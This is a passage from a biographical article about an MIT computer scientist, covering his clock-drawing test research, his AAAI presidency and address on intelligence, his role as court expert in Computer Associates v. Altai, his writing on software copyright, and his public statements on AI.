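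In 2016 William Souillard-Mandar, Davis, Penney and their co-authors published a study of how well such measurements could identify cognitive conditions. They wanted clinicians to be able to follow the reasoning behind a score, so they built short scoring tables and lists of if-then rules alongside more complex models. Unlike MYCIN's rules, these were learned by a program from patients' data, but a specialist can still read and question them.

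The researchers wrote software versions of several existing scoring systems for comparison. Their own readable models were more accurate, though the researchers said these models needed further validation. Because software also applied the older systems, the comparison does not directly show whether the new models would outperform an experienced clinician looking at the same drawing.

Davis and Penney's software became DCTclock, which the health technology company Linus Health has licensed, according to MIT CSAIL. Its inclusion in *Time*'s 2021 list of inventions brought public attention but is not clinical evidence.

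Inventors usually receive a share of licence income, so Davis and Penney probably have a financial interest in the test's success, and Linus Health certainly does. This does not justify dismissing their results, but studies by researchers without such an interest, on patients the developers did not recruit, are better evidence of how well DCTclock works in ordinary clinics.

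## AAAI presidency, software copyright and views on AI

Davis's two-year term as president of AAAI probably began in 1995. MIT CSAIL says he was elected that year, but he was already president-elect in September 1994.

### Advising the government on research

Part of the job was to advise the government on what AI research to fund. In April 1994 AAAI held a meeting to help ARPA plan a decade of basic research. Davis edited the resulting advice with Barbara Grosz of Harvard, his predecessor as president. Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, organised the case around four kinds of system that the research could make possible:

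- simulations with realistic artificial people, for training crisis managers among others
- information specialists that find what a user needs from a vague request
- "project coaches" that help a team design or run something complicated
- teams of robots for dangerous or tedious work

They expected limited versions within five years and full ones in "at least one to two decades". Programs that could answer vague requests on almost any subject reached the general public in the early 2020s, nearly thirty years later, so the forecast holds only because of the words "at least". The project coach would record why designers had made each decision, which was also one aim of the sketching tools Davis's group later developed.

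A second report, edited by Weld, Marks and Bobrow (1995), followed in September 1995, after Davis's term had begun. It came from a workshop that AAAI organised with the National Science Foundation on what AI could contribute to the National Information Infrastructure, the government's programme for nationwide computer networks. It is unclear what part, if any, Davis had in the report, or how much of the association's work in those years was his doing.

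The president also addressed the association's national conference. Grosz spoke in 1994 about computer systems that collaborate with people and published the talk as *Collaborative Systems* (Grosz, 1996). In his 1996 address, Davis asked what AI researchers meant by intelligence.

### The 1996 address

The published version is *What Are Intelligence?* (Davis, 1998). Davis used the plural verb because he thought intelligence was a collection, much as British speakers say "Oxford have won" because a team has many members.

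Davis began with disagreements within AI. He took up a theme from his 1993 paper on knowledge representation and traced the field's ideas of intelligent reasoning to five older disciplines.

| Discipline | What counts as reasoning intelligently | Where it led in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical logic | Formal calculation, usually deduction | Prolog, a programming language based on logic |
| Psychology | Behaving as human problem-solvers do | Expert systems |
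| Biology | Responses that emerge from many simple connected units | Neural networks |
| Statistics | Obeying the laws of probability | Causal networks |
| Economics | Choosing well, given one's values and preferences | Rational agents |

The five approaches differ in more than technique. A logician thinks mathematics can define reasoning and looks for a short, exact description of it, while a researcher in the psychological tradition sees reasoning as a natural phenomenon that may have no short description. The two will choose different experiments and disagree about what counts as success. Davis's work on MYCIN belonged to the psychological tradition, but he thought AI could pursue all five approaches.

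He then turned to evolution, which he compared to a blind search that keeps whatever works well enough. In the human eye, light must cross other layers before it reaches the light-sensitive cells at the back, whereas the octopus has a similar eye with the layers reversed. Human breathing responds mainly to carbon dioxide rather than oxygen. A diver who breathes hard before going under lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood, and may then black out from lack of oxygen without feeling the need for air.

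Davis argued that if the body is such a patchwork, the mind probably is too. He called the human mind "a 400,000-year-old legacy application", meaning old software that people have kept patching and never redesigned. He reviewed six theories of why human brains grew, including ones based on the demands of throwing stones accurately, remembering where fruit ripens and managing social relations. In several of them, abstract thought is a by-product of abilities that evolved for another purpose.

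This part of the address is suggestive but weak as evidence. Davis admitted that thought leaves few fossils, and he quoted the biologist Richard Lewontin's view that writing on the evolution of cognition is speculation and storytelling. He replied that he was relying only on the general character of the theories, not on the truth of any one. Even so, he was arguing by analogy from anatomy to thought.

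To accommodate the different views, Davis borrowed the philosopher Aaron Sloman's idea that AI explores the "design space of intelligences". Human intelligence is one of many possible designs, and animals provide others. Clark's nutcracker, a bird, hides about 30,000 seeds at some 6,000 sites and recovers roughly half of them in winter. Vervet monkeys seem able to infer that if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C.

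Davis thought researchers had neglected two regions of this space, one of which was reasoning with diagrams. To show that any triangle consists of two right-angled triangles, most people would draw a triangle, drop a perpendicular from one corner to the opposite side and see that it works. But every drawing is a particular triangle. If one angle is obtuse, the perpendicular has to start from that corner, because from either of the others it falls outside the triangle. A person who had drawn only acute angles might never notice this. Davis wanted programs that could use a concrete drawing and still reach general conclusions. He and two colleagues had begun with a program that labelled a specific diagram with the general relations among its parts.

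The other was that thinking is partly a way of reliving experience. In one experiment, stroke patients who could no longer report things on their left imagined standing at the north end of a familiar town square. They described the buildings to the south and west but none to the east. When they imagined standing at the south end, they described the east side and omitted the western buildings they had just listed. In other experiments, people took longer to compare two pictured shapes the further they had to turn one in their minds to match the other. Davis speculated that people solve such problems by re-enacting what they would see and do, using the same mental machinery. The experiments support a close link between imagining and seeing, but they are much weaker support for his wider suggestion that a significant part of all thinking works this way.

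### Many mechanisms or a few principles

Davis therefore predicted that AI would have more in common with biology than with physics, and that researchers might spend "a long time collecting a wide variety of mechanisms" instead of finding a few simple principles.

This has not been a good forecast of how to build AI. Most of the progress since the early 2010s has come from neural networks, which researchers train with a few general methods on very large datasets. A single network can now write software, translate, interpret photographs and answer medical questions, although nobody built a separate mechanism for each. Adding data and computing power has repeatedly improved all these abilities at once.

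Researchers have disagreed about how far this can go. AAAI (2025) published a study of the field's future by 24 researchers its president had chosen. It included a survey of 475 people, about three-quarters of whom thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They answered in 2024 and early 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

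Davis's evidence concerned the human mind, and a successful AI design doesn't show that the mind is simple, any more than an aeroplane shows that birds are. Nor does one successful design rule out others. But these points defend only half of what he claimed, because he also applied his conclusion to AI as a discipline.

A better defence is that a simple process can produce something messy. Evolution works by simple variation and selection, and on Davis's own account it produced a very messy mind. Training a neural network is also a fairly simple procedure, and the trained network contains a tangle of mechanisms that researchers are still trying to identify. Davis seems to have been right to expect this tangle, but he was wrong to assume that researchers would have to gather the pieces themselves.

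### Computer Associates v. Altai

By then Davis had also become involved in software law. In 1988 Computer Associates sued a competitor, Altai, for copying. Both companies sold programs that schedule jobs on IBM mainframes. The Computer Associates product had a component called ADAPTER, which translated the program's requests so that it could run on any of three IBM operating systems. Claude Arney, a programmer, left Computer Associates for Altai in 1984 and took ADAPTER's source code with him. He used it to write a similar component, OSCAR, about 30% of which came from ADAPTER.

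Nobody else at Altai knew this until the company was sued. Altai then locked the stolen code away, kept Arney off the project and had eight other programmers rewrite the copied parts. It conceded that the first OSCAR infringed copyright and had to pay $364,444. The court still had to decide whether the rewritten version, which shared almost no code with ADAPTER, infringed by having a similar structure.

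The judge, George Pratt, expected difficult technical evidence from both sides. With their consent, he appointed Davis as the court's own expert, which federal judges seldom do. Davis wrote a report comparing the programs, and lawyers for both companies cross-examined him at the trial in the spring of 1990.

The most influential precedent was *Whelan v. Jaslow*, a 1986 case about software for running a dental laboratory. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself. The judges in *Whelan* had treated the program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not strictly necessary to that purpose as expression, which gave the owner very broad rights. Pratt (1991) rejected that approach in *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc*, relying heavily on two objections from Davis.

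The first was that a program consists of smaller programs, which consist of even smaller ones, and each has at least one idea of its own. Many of these programs are so routine that almost any programmer would write them.

Davis also told the court that a program is both text and behaviour. The text is the code, and the behaviour is what the program does when it runs, such as moving a paragraph or adding a column of figures. Each has its own structure, and the two structures can differ greatly, because routines need not run in the order they appear in the code. The judges in *Whelan* had treated "structure", "sequence" and "organization" as synonyms, which Davis called "exactly wrong technically".

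He then estimated how much each kind of similarity should matter. He gave the code a weight of 1,000. He gave 100 each to the parameter lists, which set out the information passed between parts of a program, and the macros, which are single instructions that set off a series of operations. He gave 1 to the list of services the program requested from the operating system, and no weight to the chart of its general organisation, because it was too simple and obvious.

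These figures were his judgements, not measurements, but the result didn't depend on their exact size. The rewritten code had no significant similarity to ADAPTER. Davis could not determine whether Altai had copied the parameter lists and macros to any significant extent, and the companies' experts didn't supply enough evidence when he invited more. Since Computer Associates had the burden of proof, Pratt ruled that the new OSCAR did not infringe.

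### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Computer Associates appealed, partly arguing that Pratt had relied too much on Davis's personal opinions. The appeal court's decision, *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (Walker, 1992), upheld Pratt's copyright ruling and set out a three-step test for deciding whether one program unlawfully copies another's structure.

Suppose a company has a program that reminds customers about unpaid bills, and accuses a competitor of copying its structure. In the abstraction step, the court describes the company's program at several levels, from individual lines of code, through the modules and the information they exchange, to the general purpose of getting bills paid.

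In the filtration step, the court removes whatever copyright doesn't protect. It removes the program's general purpose, because that is an idea. It also removes a module that sorts bills by date in the only efficient way, a file layout that the bank requires, and a routine in the public domain. Perhaps all that remains is an unusual division of work among the modules, which neither efficiency nor the bank required.

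In the comparison step, the court checks whether the competitor's program has that division of work and how important the division is to the original. If the competitor copied only the sorting and the bank's layout, there is no infringement.

*Altai* produced this test, as MIT CSAIL says, but the judges devised it, not Davis. They built it from a 1930 decision about plays and a method of successive filtering in a standard copyright treatise. Davis gave them a technical account of programs to which they could apply it. Walker called Davis's opinion "instrumental in dismantling the intricacies of computer science".

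His role also affected the use of experts. In that court's earlier copyright cases, an expert could help show that copying had occurred, but whether it was unlawful depended on the reaction of ordinary people. That test works for songs and novels, but the appeal judges accepted that few ordinary people, judges included, can compare two programs, so they left trial judges free to decide how much expert help to take. They rejected the complaint about Davis because Pratt had made the decision himself.

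Altai's victory was only partial, because after a rehearing the appeal judges sent the trade secrets claim against the company back to the lower court, on the grounds that even a rewritten program might contain secrets that Arney had brought with him.

The test is now widely used, but it drew criticism at once. Butler (1992) argued in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright* that the court had failed to establish a coherent doctrine and had played down the underlying tension. His criticism has merit because, although the three steps show a judge what to look for, two competent experts could still disagree about whether efficiency required a particular module. The judges conceded that the limits of protection were "not completely clear" and that copyright suited software badly. The test is still an improvement on *Whelan* because it makes a court examine the parts of a program before deciding who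 owns them.

### A different law for software

Davis developed the distinction between text and behaviour further in *A Manifesto Concerning the Legal Protection of Computer Programs*, a 1994 article in the *Columbia Law Review*. He wrote it with the law professors Pamela Samuelson and Jerome Reichman, and with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus.

They argued that people buy a program for what it does, and hardly ever for its code. But copyright mainly protects the code, so a competitor can watch a successful program at work, write different code that behaves the same way and sell it. Other laws don't fill the gap. A patent requires a real inventive step, and most improvements in software are small. Trade secrecy helps little when anyone who uses the product can see much of its clever design. If imitation is quick and cheap, companies may not recover what they spent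 on the original.

Extending copyright to cover behaviour would create the opposite problem, since copyright lasts for decades and could keep competitors from useful methods long after the inventor had made a fair profit. The four instead proposed a new, short-term protection that would stop competitors from cloning a program's behaviour until the developer had had time to earn a return. After that, anybody could use it. In 1996 they presented their view to computer scientists in *Communications of the ACM*.

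Their account of the problem is more convincing than their solution. A court applying the new law would have to decide how similar two programs' behaviour must be before one is a clone, and how long protection should last in markets that move at very different speeds. Those questions are about as hard as separating ideas from expression. The economic danger also looks smaller in hindsight, because investment in software grew enormously even though Congress never passed such a law. That growth weakens the claim that the industry needed a new law, but it doesn't prove the four wrong, since companies found other defences, such as running programs on their own servers.

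Davis also advised official bodies on these questions. According to MIT CSAIL, he sat on a National Academy of Sciences panel on software in 1991 and on the advisory board for a congressional study published in 1992. He was also an expert in the Justice Department's investigation of the Inslaw affair, in which a software company accused the government of stealing its program.

### *The Digital Dilemma*

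Davis chaired a National Academy study of copyright on computer networks. Its report, *The Digital Dilemma*, appeared in February 2000, when people had just begun to exchange music over the internet in large numbers. The dilemma was that the technology that lets almost anybody read, hear or see a work also lets almost anybody make and distribute perfect copies at little cost. The same technology can give publishers tighter control than they ever had over paper.

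The committee's most original point was that control over copying can become control over reading on a network, because a computer has to copy a file to display it. Reading a printed book doesn't involve copying it, so a law against copying doesn't restrict readers. The committee suggested that the copy may no longer be a good foundation for copyright law, and recommended research into alternatives.

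The committee was also concerned about libraries and archives. A library that buys a book can keep and lend it indefinitely, but one that pays for access to a database may have nothing left when the subscription ends. The committee thought that technical locks could be useful against piracy without being perfect, and that a sensible way of selling a work might protect it as well as a lock or a lawsuit. It advised against a general overhaul of copyright law at that time, because too little was known about how people and markets would adapt.

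That caution was reasonable, but it left the hardest question open, because the committee doubted the law's foundation and still advised against rebuilding it. The report is the work of the whole committee, so it is a poor guide to which of its conclusions Davis favoured most.

### Public statements on AI

MIT has listed "AI and ethics" among Davis's interests, but he doesn't appear to have published any substantial statement of his own on AI safety. He joined the History of AI Board in January 2021, according to Boston Global Forum's *Senior CSAIL Professor joins the History of AI Board* (2021). *The History of AI (HAI)* describes the board's task as approving the events, people and achievements that go into an online chronicle of the field, so his membership isn't evidence of a position on AI policy.

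In April 2023, Davis and 18 other current and former leaders of AAAI signed a letter that is the nearest he has come to a public position on AI. They didn't ask for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which a widely publicised open letter had just called for. They wanted governments to fund research on large models, encourage risk assessment, regulate applications "insightfully" and act against criminal uses. They asked companies to give university researchers access to their models and to be open about their work on safety and fairness.

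Their list of concerns included errors, biased recommendations, loss of privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, but not AI systems escaping human control. By signing, Davis endorsed these general positions, but his signature is not evidence of what he thinks about the more extreme risks or their likelihood.
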